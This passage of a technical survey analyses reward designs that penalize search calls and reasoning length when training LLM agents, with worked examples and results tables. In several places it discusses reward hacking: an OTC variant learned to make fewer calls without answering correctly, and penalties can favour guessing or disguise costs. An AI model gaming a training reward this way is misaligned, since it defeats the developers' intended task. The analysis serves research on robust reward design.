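| 3 | 46.0% | 0.310 | 0.184 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 0.270 | 0.094 | 0.235 |

If an agent had to search the same number of times on every question, its reward under OTC's factor would be highest if it stopped after two searches, which lowers accuracy by 4 points and halves the number of searches. With an additive penalty of 0.2 per search, its reward would be highest if it didn't search at all, and its accuracy would be 18.5%.

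The average curve doesn't show how much questions differ, though. When the agent chose when to stop, it made 523 searches, or 2.6 per question, and scored 46.5%. On 70 of the 200 questions, it kept searching after it could already answer correctly. It still answered 60 of those correctly, so the extra searches only cost money, but it got the other 10 wrong. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* calculates that an agent with perfect hindsight could have scored the same 46.5% with 25% fewer searches, or just under two per question. A uniform budget of two searches scored 43.0%, so choosing the number for each question could add up to 3.5 points at about the same cost. No real agent has that hindsight, but a penalty that works well would recover some of the difference.

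### Why OTC multiplies instead of adding

Wang and colleagues tried adding the tool factor to the correctness reward and found this unstable and worse. In a footnote, without figures, they report that the model learned to earn more reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly, which they call reward hacking.

If the two terms are added and $c$ is 4, a wrong answer with no calls earns 1, and a correct answer with four calls earns 1.5. The agent is certain of the 1 but gets the 1.5 only if four searches succeed. On the invented hard question, the expected rewards for 0 to 3 searches are 1.02, 0.92, 0.83 and 1.19. Three searches are still best, but as with the penalty of 0.19, an agent finds this out only by continuing through two searches that each lower its expected reward.

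Questions that the agent cannot answer at any depth make this worse. On such a question, an additive reward is highest if the agent gives up at once, while a gated reward is 0 whatever the agent does. With GRPO, even a tiny additive penalty determines the whole update when all attempts fail. This is the main reason the small additive penalty that suited all three invented questions is riskier than it looks. Every group of failed attempts trains the agent to search less, and hard questions produce many such groups early in training.

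Ye and colleagues argue for multiplying for the related reason that an additive step penalty can score a success below a failure. At 0.2 per search, a correct answer after six searches earns −0.2, less than a wrong answer with no searches.

Experiments on reasoning length also support limiting the reward for economy to correct answers. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a bonus for short answers did better when only correct answers could earn it. When wrong answers could earn it too, accuracy was lower and outputs were longer. The paper attributes this to short wrong answers and long right ones earning similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten the right ones. Wang and colleagues saw a failure in a different direction, but in both cases the problem came from rewarding economy on failed attempts.

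### Gates that leak

Because OTC multiplies the reward by a factor that favors fewer tool calls, a wrong answer gains nothing from making fewer calls as long as its reward is zero. But some training setups also give the model a small reward for putting its answer in the required format, which a wrong answer can earn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer then earns more with fewer calls. They consider this acceptable because failing with fewer calls is better than failing with more, and a correct answer still earns much more.

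The harm depends on the size of the format reward. Suppose we add a format reward of 0.2 to the invented hard question and multiply the total reward by $1 - 0.2n$. The expected rewards for 0 to 3 searches become 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.32, so three searches still earn the most, but the first two now lower the reward. With a format reward of 0.5, the expected rewards become 0.52, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.44, so the agent earns the most by answering immediately in perfect format, even though its answer is wrong 98% of the time.

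*OThink-SRR1* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes its efficiency bonus depend on the retrieved evidence instead of the final answer. The agent earns a bonus of up to 0.2 if the last document it retrieved contains the reference answer, even if its own answer is wrong. The bonus shrinks once the agent exceeds a set number of searches. An agent that answers correctly from memory earns only the base reward of 0.1, so unlike OTC, this reward does not push the agent to avoid search. It does contain a hidden penalty on searches that verify an answer. If the agent finds the answer, then runs one more search to check it and retrieves a document that doesn't contain the answer, its reward can fall from as much as 1.8 to 0.1, a loss far larger than the efficiency bonus.

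### What the accuracy guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues also claim that, in theory, multiplying reduces tool calls without compromising accuracy. They take the proof from Arora and Zanette, who call their own setting highly simplified. The proof treats the model as a table that can assign any probability to any response, and assumes that the model can produce at least one correct response to every question. Under these assumptions, a model that maximizes correctness alone reaches 100% accuracy. So does a model that maximizes the gated reward, because it can put all its probability on the shortest correct response.

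This is an odd ideal for a search agent. The correct response with the fewest calls is always one that gives the answer without searching, because the model could happen to write the right words for any question. Under the proof's assumptions, the best possible agent therefore answers every question correctly without searching. Real agents have to decide when to stop while unsure of the answer, with a $p(0)$ of 0.30 or 0.02, and a gated reward can then favor stopping too early, as the slow, steady question showed. So it isn't surprising that accuracy fell in some of OTC's experiments, mostly with the smaller model, though it held up in others.

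### The shortest correct attempt as a yardstick

The GRPO version of OTC avoids one fault of a fixed curve. If no attempt at a hard question succeeds with fewer than three searches, $\hat d$ is 3 and the three searches are not penalized. But $\hat d$ comes from the agent's own attempts, so it can be too high or too low.

The reference $\hat d$ can be too low because of luck. Wang and colleagues found training more stable when they kept the smallest $\hat d$ seen so far across repeated passes over the data, but this means that one lucky guess lowers the reference permanently. On the invented hard question, an attempt without searching is right 2% of the time, so if the agent makes 50 such attempts during training, the chance of at least one correct guess is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. After that, a correct answer after three searches earns 0.59 instead of 1. Ye and colleagues object more generally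 that the reference moves with the agent, so the requirement gets stricter as the agent's attempts get shorter.

The estimated minimum can also be too high. If every attempt at an easy question uses four searches when fewer would be enough, the shortest correct attempt also uses four, and the reward doesn't penalize the unnecessary ones. *AdaTIR* argues that such a biased estimate leaves redundant calls in place.

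### What group comparison does to a penalty

The stopping rule concerns expected reward, but GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, which can change the size and even the sign of the signal. *AdaTIR* calls one such effect sign reversal. When every attempt in the group is right, those with more calls than average get a negative advantage, as the three-search attempt did in the earlier example with five right answers. This is partly what the penalty is meant to do, but the shorter attempts may have been right by luck.

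*AdaTIR* computes separate advantages for correctness and efficiency, then limits the size of the efficiency part to 99% of the correctness part plus a small constant. In a group with two right answers out of five, each right answer starts with a correctness advantage of about +1.22. The efficiency part, which *AdaTIR* weights by 0.9, can lower that to about +0.13, minus a small amount for the constant. When every attempt in a group is right, the correctness part is zero, so the small constant alone limits the efficiency part, and an attempt with many calls can still get a weak negative signal.

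Kim and colleagues handle the same situation by discarding any group whose attempts all succeed or all fail, which they check before applying the length penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't encourage shorter attempts on tasks the agent always solves, where cutting waste is safest. This mattered little for them because they generated tasks of middling difficulty for the agent and so discarded few groups.

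Peng and colleagues identify a different distortion in groups with mixed results. A wrong attempt earns 0 with no length penalty, which lowers the average penalty against which the right attempts are compared. Their argument concerns tokens, but the same arithmetic applies to searches. If two of five attempts are right and average three searches, the right attempts are compared with $\frac{2}{5} \times 3 = 1.2$ searches, so one of ordinary length looks too long. They propose comparing lengths only among the correct attempts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation already undoes part of the distortion. For example, if both right attempts use three searches, each gets a normalized advantage of +1.22 with or without the penalty.

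### A budget set before training

A reference that comes from outside the agent's own attempts cannot drift with them. The reward that Ye and colleagues use is

$$R = V\left[1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1 - u)\big)\right], \qquad u = \frac{n}{B} + (1 - \text{coverage})$$

where $B$ is the estimated number of calls the task needs, coverage is the agent's evidence coverage, and $\gamma$ sets how steep the penalty is. Repeated calls count twice. The value $V$ is 1 for a correct answer. A wrong one earns partial credit for the evidence it found, limited to less than a third, so that the best failure stays below the worst success. Near the budget, one more call lowers the factor by about $0.5\gamma/B$, which is 0.17 for a budget of 3 and 0.05 for a budget of 10 if $\gamma$ is 1.

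The coverage term changes the stopping rule. Suppose the slow, steady question has a budget of 3, and each search finds a third of the evidence. Each search then adds a third to $u$ for the step used and subtracts a third for the evidence found, so $u$ stays at 1 and the factor doesn't change. Any search that raises the chance of a correct answer is worth making, and the agent should make all three. A correct guess without searching also has a $u$ of 1, so it gets no bonus for using fewer searches.

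Ye and colleagues argue correctly that, in the formula, a badly estimated budget changes the strength of the pressure but not its direction. That strength, however, determines whether stopping early gives a higher expected reward. If the same question had a budget of 1, the expected rewards with $\gamma = 1$, leaving partial credit aside, would be 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.25, so the agent would again do best not to search.

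## Penalties on the length of the reasoning text

Like a penalty on searches, a per-token penalty on reasoning text doesn't distinguish between rechecking an answer the model already has and working toward one it doesn't have yet. Researchers have studied this mostly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The mathematics tests run from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) through MATH-500 and AMC23 to AIME, an American competition with only 30 problems a year. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences there mean little, even when researchers sample each problem many times.

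### Half the tokens, at very different prices

In February 2025, Arora and Zanette halved the number of tokens a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used and lost less than 5% of its accuracy. In their gated reward, $1 - \alpha f$, the length term is

$$f = \sigma\left(\frac{L - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the attempt, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the mean and standard deviation come from the correct attempts at the same question. A correct answer of average length has an $f$ of 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation longer has 0.73. A question whose correct answers are all long therefore costs no more than one whose correct answers are all short.

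Their model could already reason well when the penalty was introduced. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, applied the same reward from the start of reinforcement learning and found much larger losses. Average accuracy on logic puzzles was 68%, against 79% without a penalty, and in three mathematics set-ups it was 5 to 12 points lower. The penalty was a rival to their own method, although they tuned its strength for each set-up. The largest loss came with DeepScaleR, a training recipe that starts from a model that can already reason, so prior ability doesn't fully protect a model.

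A plain additive penalty can do worse. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.005 per token whether or not the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows the reward this formula gives for their measured averages on GSM8K.

| Training updates | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Average reward |
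|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

Accuracy fell by a third while the reward rose by about 40%. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, cutting two tokens raises the reward as much as one percentage point of accuracy, so the model gained reward by shortening its answers even as accuracy fell. Its answers were also short to begin with, and probably contained little filler to cut. Accuracy fell on all three of the other arithmetic tests too, for example from 97.8% to 83.9% on MultiArith, the easiest. A per-token penalty has to be judged against the usual length of an answer. At 0.005 per token, the penalty on a 5,000-token answer would be 25 times the reward for a correct answer.

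### Too long and too short

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained two small models without a length penalty and with three methods of length control at various strengths. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no prior training in long reasoning. Its accuracy generally rose with output length, and every increase in the penalty lowered accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger reasoning model, was most accurate with a moderate penalty and less accurate with a weaker or stronger one.

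To find out why, they had the second model answer each problem 16 or 64 times. They recorded whether the most common answer was correct and what share of the attempts gave it.

- When outputs were too long, the most common answer was correct as often as before, or more often, but fewer attempts gave it. The model knew roughly where the answer was and wandered off more.
- When outputs were too short, the most common answer was itself more often wrong, and the attempts also disagreed more. Nohara and colleagues call this under-thinking.

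Suppose that 6 of 10 attempts at a problem give the correct answer, and that longer reasoning lowers this to 4 of 10, while the other six attempts each give a different wrong answer. A vote among the ten still picks the correct answer. If a penalty that is too strong makes most attempts give the same wrong answer, voting can't correct it, so the damage is harder to undo.

Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the peak. It remained when they gave every run the same computing time, so that runs with short outputs got more updates, and when they doubled the limit on output length from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. But only one of their two models had a peak. They suggest that a model still learning to reason needs long, exploratory outputs to discover what works. This is plausible, but the two models differ in more than prior training, and both are very small by current standards.

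### Why short attempts are right more often

*Re2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 attempts at each problem from two models and found that shorter attempts were more often correct, both across the whole test set and among attempts at the same problem. This seems to contradict the points above, because it suggests that forcing a model to be brief ought to help.

The length of an attempt is partly a result of how it is going. In the long attempts that Wang, Xu and colleagues read, the model had typically made a serious mistake early on, such as choosing the wrong approach, which led it to spend thousands of tokens without recovering and to give a wrong answer. They checked this by cutting wrong attempts off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and having the model continue from there. For most of these attempts, continuing from the 20% point was already much less likely to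 succeed than starting over.

Suppose that 60% of a model's attempts at a problem start well, take 1,000 tokens and are right 80% of the time. The other 40% start badly, take 3,000 tokens and are right 20% of the time. A length penalty could shorten the average attempt in several ways.

| Change | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1,800 |
| 80% of attempts start well instead of 60% | 68% | 1,400 |
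| Every attempt must stop at 1,000 tokens, so bad starts never recover | 48% | 1,000 |
| Every attempt drops half its text, including needed steps, and succeeds 60% or 10% of the time | 40% | 900 |

A length penalty rewards all three changes, and it rewards the harmful ones more per attempt because they save more tokens. Which one a model learns depends on what is easiest to change. This would explain the peak that Nohara and colleagues found if a mild penalty mostly favors better starts, while a strong one leads the model to drop needed steps once its starts can't improve further.

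Training on correctness alone can also shorten outputs, because it reinforces correct attempts, which tend to be the shorter ones. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), ordinary GRPO without a length term cut Qwen3-14B's outputs from 8,325 tokens to 6,975 and raised its average accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4%. In Yuan and colleagues' work on logic puzzles, however, outputs grew during training without a penalty, as the model was still learning how to solve the puzzles.

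Training a model on its shortest attempts may not shorten its outputs. Nohara and colleagues tried to reproduce a method that samples 16 attempts and trains on the 8 shortest, and the outputs were longer than when they trained with no length control. They guess that the filter also removes the long wrong attempts, so the model never learns to avoid them.

### Two faults of the simple penalty

Peng and colleagues trace the losses to two faults in the usual gated reward, which pays $1 - \gamma L$ for a correct answer of length $L$ and 0 for a wrong one. They call the first dilution of the length baseline. As with searches, wrong attempts lower the average against which GRPO compares the correct ones. If $\rho$ is the share of attempts in a group that are correct and $\bar L$ the average length of those correct attempts, the advantage of a correct attempt, before GRPO divides by the standard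 deviation, is

$$A = (1 - \rho) - \gamma\,(L - \rho \bar L)$$

Peng and colleagues conclude that the fault over-penalizes correct answers on hard problems, where $\rho$ is small. The algebra supports a narrower conclusion. Measuring length against $\rho \bar L$ instead of $\bar L$ adds the same penalty, $\gamma \bar L (1 - \rho)$, to every correct attempt in the group. This lowers the reward for a correct answer but gives the model no extra reason to prefer a shorter correct attempt to a longer one.

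Their experiment fits that reading better than it fits their own interpretation. When they computed the length comparison over the whole group instead of only the correct attempts, outputs grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens on MATH-500 and from 9,616 to 11,111 on AIME 2025, and accuracy changed by about a point or less in either direction. Dilution seems to blur the length signal more than it strengthens it.

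The second fault is that a fixed penalty per token doesn't account for the difficulty of the problem. Before training, Peng and colleagues' model used 1,683 tokens per answer on GSM8K and 12,158 on AIME 2025. If a correct answer earned 1 before a hypothetical penalty of 0.00005 per token, a typical correct answer would earn 0.92 on GSM8K and 0.39 on AIME. A penalty low enough to be fair to AIME, say 0.00001, would take less than 0.02 from the GSM8K answer, leaving little incentive to shorten it.

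To correct the mismatch, they multiply the length term by $\rho$, so it nearly vanishes on problems the model rarely solves. Removing this scaling left accuracy on MATH-500 almost unchanged (86.3% against 86.2%) but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%, and reduced token use by only 6%. The mismatch is the better supported of the two faults, although the 4.6-point drop on AIME amounts to 22 of 480 sampled answers.

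The next table gives accuracy and average tokens for their 1.5-billion-parameter model after training with no penalty, with the simple linear penalty, and with both corrections.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 86.1%, 4,166 | 76.1%, 6,953 | 25.0%, 11,202 |
| Linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 84.3%, 3,069 | 74.5%, 5,336 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
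| Both corrections | 85.0%, 1,211 | 86.2%, 3,248 | 76.3%, 5,556 | 26.5%, 9,616 |

The linear penalty did the most harm on the easiest test, where it removed 78% of the tokens and lowered the score by 9 points. On AIME it removed 9% of the tokens and lowered the score by 1.7 points. A second model, already trained with reinforcement learning, lost 10 points on GSM8K and used only 224 tokens per answer. So the linear penalty wasn't too lenient on easy problems here. The likely reason is that under GRPO even a tiny penalty determines the whole update when all the attempts at a question are correct, so the model keeps shortening its answers until it starts making mistakes. Training used only 2,470 competition problems, and the shortening seems to have carried over to simpler ones.

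### Charging for each step

A penalty on the whole answer also doesn't indicate which part the model should drop. Li and colleagues try to supply this information with a four-stage method called SWAP.

1. It cuts the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps.
2. After each step, it measures how probable the model finds the correct answer. The step's gain is the rise in the logarithm of that probability.
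3. If the whole answer is longer than the median correct attempt at the same problem, it computes a total penalty, which is the excess as a fraction of the median. An answer of 6,000 tokens against a median of 4,000 gets 0.5.
4. It divides this total among the steps, with the largest shares going to the steps with the smallest gains. The step-level signal affects only correct answers.

They compared this adaptive penalty with a uniform one, which spreads the same total penalty evenly over the steps, and a static one, which applies a fixed penalty to each step. All three runs, and a fourth with no penalty, rewarded correct answers and useful steps. The model was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The averages in the table cover six tests, including AMC23 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

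| Penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.4% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| None | 85.7% | 32.5% | 24.4% | 18.9% | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Static | 83.7% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 18.3% | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| Uniform | 86.4% | 32.9% | 25.4% | 18.7% | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Adaptive | 86.5% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 19.8% | 46.5% | 4,367 |

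Compared with no penalty, the static penalty cut tokens by 56%. It lowered scores by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and 3.8 on AIME 2025, but by only 2 on MATH-500 and less than 1 on code. The losses were largest on the hard mathematics, as expected from the mismatch argument. But the static run also produced by far the shortest answers, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the penalty had the wrong form or was too strong.

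Most of the recovered accuracy came with the uniform penalty, which does not depend on the value of each step and applies only to length beyond that of the median correct attempt. The adaptive penalty, which weights steps by their gain, then cut token use by another 21% with about the same accuracy. On AIME 2025, it scored below both the uniform penalty and no penalty, although by only a few answers.

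Li and colleagues report 56.3% fewer tokens and accuracy 4.3 points higher than the original model's. Most of the accuracy gain came from the training itself, since the run without a penalty had already gained 3.4 points. The penalty itself cut tokens by 34% with no loss in average accuracy, which is still a good result. On code, a 7-billion-parameter version cut its outputs from 31,055 tokens to 16,929, while accuracy fell from 31.5% to 30.9%.

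The measure of a step's value predicts fairly well how much the step matters. Li and colleagues deleted single steps from 570 correct attempts and let the model finish again. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when they deleted a high-gain step, 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-gain step. Only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5. These results are the best direct evidence that a model can omit some of its reasoning text with little loss of accuracy. Computing the measure requires the correct answer, so it can guide training but can't be used to decide when a model should stop reasoning in actual use.

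Xie, Liu and colleagues found a related pattern when they replaced stretches of reasoning with compressed internal representations. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, compressing random stretches lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 54.7% to 17.3%, while leaving every number written out kept it at 51.8%. However, leaving the numbers written out also kept about 80% of the text, compared with 30% under random compression, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the numbers.

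### Penalties that wait, and penalties that ease off

The timing of a length reward also matters. Yuan and colleagues first tried one modeled on the reward for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI. It ranged from 0.5 for the shortest attempt in each group to −0.5 for the longest, and it could lower the score of a wrong attempt but not raise it. When they applied it from the first update on logic puzzles, outputs quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. The Kimi developers had added their length reward only after the main stage of reinforcement learning, noting that it can harm training if it starts early.

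The alternative that Yuan and colleagues propose is a lazy length penalty, which applies only when three conditions hold:

- the answer is correct;
- it is more than a set margin longer than the shortest correct attempt at the same problem (200 tokens in the puzzle experiment);
- accuracy on the current batch of problems is no more than 5 points below the best so far.

The third condition suspends the length penalty when the model's accuracy starts to fall and restores it once accuracy recovers. The table gives results on the logic puzzles with a 7-billion-parameter model.

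| Length reward | Accuracy | Tokens, averaged over training | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi's, after the main stage | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Arora and Zanette's, throughout | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| Lazy | 93% | 889 | 535 |

Waiting until the main stage is over to apply the penalty is safe but saves no tokens during training, when the model generates most of its text. The lazy penalty saves tokens both during training and afterwards. Its 14-point gain in accuracy is probably specific to the puzzles. In the three mathematics set-ups, accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.7 points, and training used 11% to 33% fewer tokens. When Yuan and colleagues removed the 200-token margin or applied the penalty regardless of accuracy, outputs got shorter and accuracy fell, so both conditions help preserve accuracy.

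*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 15-billion-parameter model from the business software company ServiceNow, describes a gentler design. The team capped outputs at 16,000 tokens during training and penalized only those longer than 14,000. The penalty rises from 0 at 14,000 tokens to 1 at 16,000. For a correct answer, they multiply it by the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens therefore loses 0.5 on a problem the model always solves and 0.125 on one it solves a quarter of the time. Wrong answers always receive the full penalty for their length.

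They also trained an otherwise identical model with the full penalty on every problem. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tokens. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.3%, 16,600 | 68.8%, 10,500 | 76.4%, 3,500 | 61.4%, 14,900 |
| Same penalty on every problem | 71.7%, 11,100 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 67.7%, 7,000 |
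| Weaker penalty on hard problems | 78.3%, 11,300 | 69.8%, 5,800 | 77.3%, 1,900 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

Easing the penalty on hard problems raised scores by 6.6 points on AIME while using 2% more tokens, and by 3.1 points on code while using 6% more. The gains on the other two tests were smaller and used about 28% more tokens.

To see where the AIME gain came from, Pardinas and colleagues sorted the 30 problems by how often the model with the fixed penalty had solved them. On the six it solved least often, the other model raised accuracy from 10% to 22%, and its correct answers were about 1,500 tokens longer. The design is meant to produce this pattern, but the sorting exaggerates the gain in accuracy. Some of the six problems were selected because the first model was unlucky on them, and any second model would look better on problems chosen this way.

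The shortening is harder to explain, because answers on MMLU-Pro fell from 3,500 tokens to 1,500 or 1,900, although the penalty only starts at 14,000. Part of the effect may come from reinforcement learning itself, as it did for Qwen3-14B, but the comparison has no run without a length penalty to check this. However, the two penalties led to different lengths on GPQA, so the penalty must affect answers far below the length at which it starts.

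Pardinas and colleagues also used another model to divide the AIME reasoning into steps. The trained model took about as many steps as before but used about 35% fewer tokens for each. The share of steps that only repeated earlier results fell from 21.4% to 14.2%, while the share spent on checking rose from 5.3% to 8.1%. So a length penalty can shorten steps without reducing their number. This is better for accuracy than removing steps, though it may not be better for people who want to read the reasoning.

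### Thinking in place of calling tools

None of these experiments gave the model a search tool. An agent that has one can also respond to a length penalty by looking up what it would otherwise have worked out. A length penalty normally counts only the text the model writes, so a search adds the 15 or so tokens of the query to the count, but not the 500 tokens that come back. If the agent instead wrote 150 tokens of reasoning, the penalty would be about ten times as large.

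To work out the effect on cost, suppose a penalty halves the text per turn of the invented agent, which writes 100 tokens per turn and answers after three searches.

| Response to the penalty | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 400 | 4,400 |
| Half the text, still three searches | 200 | 4,100 |
| Half the text, four searches | 250 | 6,500 |

With one extra search, the agent writes 150 fewer tokens and reads 2,100 more. After the cache discount, the extra reading costs as much as about 570 tokens at full price, so the search saves money only if a written token costs more than 3.8 times as much as a full-price read token. Many providers charge that much, so the bill might barely change, but a developer who tracked only reasoning length would record a 38% reduction.

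Longer reasoning can also reduce the number of tool calls. The strongest models in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* thought longer and made fewer calls. One likely reason is that the agent uses the reasoning between two searches to work out what it still lacks and how to ask for it. An agent that skips this may send a vaguer query and need a second one. Unlike a penalty on reasoning length, a penalty on calls alone encourages the agent to work out or guess facts that it could have looked up, because the reasoning is not penalized.

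## Flat penalties on search steps: savings, losses and collapse

An agent penalized for each search can search less by writing a better query or by answering from memory, and the number of searches does not show which it did. *OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper that introduced the OTC reward, gives examples of both from runs on the question of whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. A Search-R1 agent, trained without a penalty, searched for Verdi, then Thomas, then the two together. An agent trained with the PPO version of OTC put both names into one query and answered after that search. An agent trained with the GRPO version recalled operas by each man and did not search.

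All three answers were right. Combining the queries did not hurt the answer, and answering from memory worked because both composers are well known. For an obscure pair, answering from memory would produce guesses. A flat penalty is the same for every search on every question, so it does not steer an agent toward writing a better query instead of guessing.

### A small charge among larger ones

Ji, Li and colleagues presented EVO-RAG in *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2025). It penalizes each step equally but adds six other reward terms. The agent can search, backtrack, answer or refuse, for up to 20 steps. Training has an exploratory stage followed by a refinement stage, and the weights on the terms also shift within each run. The table gives the paper's refinement-stage weights at the start and end of a run.

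| Term | Score before weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval bonus | +1 if a search returns a needed document, −1 if not | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Overlap penalty | Minus the similarity to the closest earlier query | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Late-search penalty | −1 for a search after the first 30% of the run that overlaps an earlier one | 0.8 to 0.4 |
| Backtracking penalty | −1 for going back | 0.5 to 1.0 |
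| Refusal reward | +1 for refusing when GPT-4o judges the evidence insufficient, −1 for refusing otherwise | 0.5 |
| Step cost | −1 for every step | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Correctness | Average of exact match and F1 for the final answer | 0.10 to 1.00 |

The step penalty is the smallest term. A search that finds a needed document earns 5 to 20 times as much as the step penalty takes away. The late-search penalty is much closer to a real penalty on searching, because under the formula any positive similarity to an earlier query triggers it, and two queries about the same question nearly always have some.

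The rising weight on correctness also offsets part of the step penalty. At the tenth step of a run, the penalty is 0.075, but taking one more step raises the value of a correct answer by 0.045. An agent that eventually answers correctly therefore loses a net 0.03 for that step, while one that answers incorrectly loses the full 0.075. The penalty thus behaves a little like a gated one, although the reward is a sum.

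Ji and colleagues tried raw step penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose 1. Their description is brief, but doubling the penalty from 0.5 to 1 seems to have lowered exact match by 0.3 points and saved 1.1 steps. They give no results for a penalty of 2.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with different mixes of the terms and tested each on HotpotQA.

| Reward | Exact match | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 8.2 |
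| Efficiency-heavy (backtracking penalty, step cost) | 55.4% | 9.0 |
| Exploration-heavy (retrieval bonus, overlap penalty) | 55.0% | 13.4 |
| Backtracking penalty, correctness | 56.2% | 11.3 |
| Backtracking penalty, correctness, overlap penalty | 56.9% | 10.1 |
| All seven terms | 57.6% | 10.4 |

The efficiency-heavy agent scored 2.2 points below the agent trained with all seven terms and took 1.4 fewer steps. It also did slightly better than the exploration-heavy agent while taking a third fewer steps, so longer runs alone did not help. But neither of these two agents was rewarded for correct answers, so comparing them can't show how a step cost affects an agent that is. The results don't include an agent trained with every term except the step cost, which would show this.

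With only penalties to guide it, the efficiency-heavy agent would have maximized its reward by answering at once, but it took 9.0 steps, more than the agent with no reward. This is probably because EVO-RAG uses direct preference optimization, which compares two continuations from the same point and makes the better one more likely. EVO-RAG discards pairs whose total rewards differ by less than 0.3, and step penalties alone produce that difference only after three to six extra steps. Under GRPO, by contrast, a tiny difference in reward can determine the whole update.

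A flat penalty also gives an agent little guidance on what to do next, because it is the same for every available action. Ji and colleagues trained agents on one term at a time and measured how often each picked the action that a learned preference model favored. The agent trained with only the step penalty did so 54.2% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from a random choice between two actions, compared with 70.3% for the agent trained with only the backtracking penalty.

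The EVO-RAG paper is inconsistent about its step counts and penalty weights. The full agent takes 10.4 steps in the results table but 9.8 in a later passage that refers to the same table. The weight on the late-search penalty rises from 0.4 to 1.2 during a run according to the text but falls according to the table of weights, so it is unclear whether the penalty on late searches grew or shrank. The abstract's claim of 15% fewer retrieval steps matches a drop from 11.5 to 9.8 against a version with fixed weights. EVO-RAG searched more than the agent that had no reward.

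### What OTC saved and what it lost

The OTC reward penalizes search calls much more heavily. Its PPO version lowers the reward along the same curve for every question as calls increase, and its GRPO version does nearly the same whenever one attempt at a question succeeds without searching. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B and 7B models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and compared them with Search-R1 agents that they trained themselves with PPO. The other five test sets measure how well the learned search behavior carries over to unfamiliar questions. Each cell gives exact match and the average number of searches, first for the 3B model and then for the 7B model.

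| Test set | Search-R1 (PPO) | OTC with PPO | OTC with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 40.3%, 1.74 | 35.5%, 1.01 | 44.4%, 1.01 |
| HotpotQA | 27.9%, 1.72 | 26.0%, 1.03 | 36.5%, 1.39 |
| TriviaQA | 56.6%, 1.58 | 55.1%, 1.01 | 60.8%, 1.05 |
| PopQA | 42.5%, 1.63 | 40.9%, 1.01 | 44.1%, 1.03 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.8%, 1.68 | 23.5%, 1.05 | 34.1%, 1.56 |
| MuSiQue | 5.1%, 1.92 | 4.5%, 1.05 | 12.4%, 1.73 |
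| Bamboogle | 6.3%, 1.77 | 6.3%, 1.02 | 26.6%, 1.55 |

With PPO, the 3B agent learned to search almost exactly once per question on all seven sets, from single-hop NQ to MuSiQue, whose questions take up to four hops. Its accuracy fell on six of the sets, with the largest drop, 4.8 points, on NQ. With GRPO, it searched about once per question on the single-hop sets and about 1.5 times on the multi-hop sets, and its accuracy rose on all seven.

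The 7B model searched much more before the penalty, so there was more to remove.

| Test set | Search-R1 (PPO) | OTC with PPO | OTC with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 44.9%, 3.28 | 44.6%, 1.04 | 44.4%, 0.99 |
| HotpotQA | 38.0%, 3.74 | 38.3%, 1.46 | 36.6%, 1.01 |
| TriviaQA | 59.6%, 3.35 | 62.3%, 1.07 | 59.7%, 0.43 |
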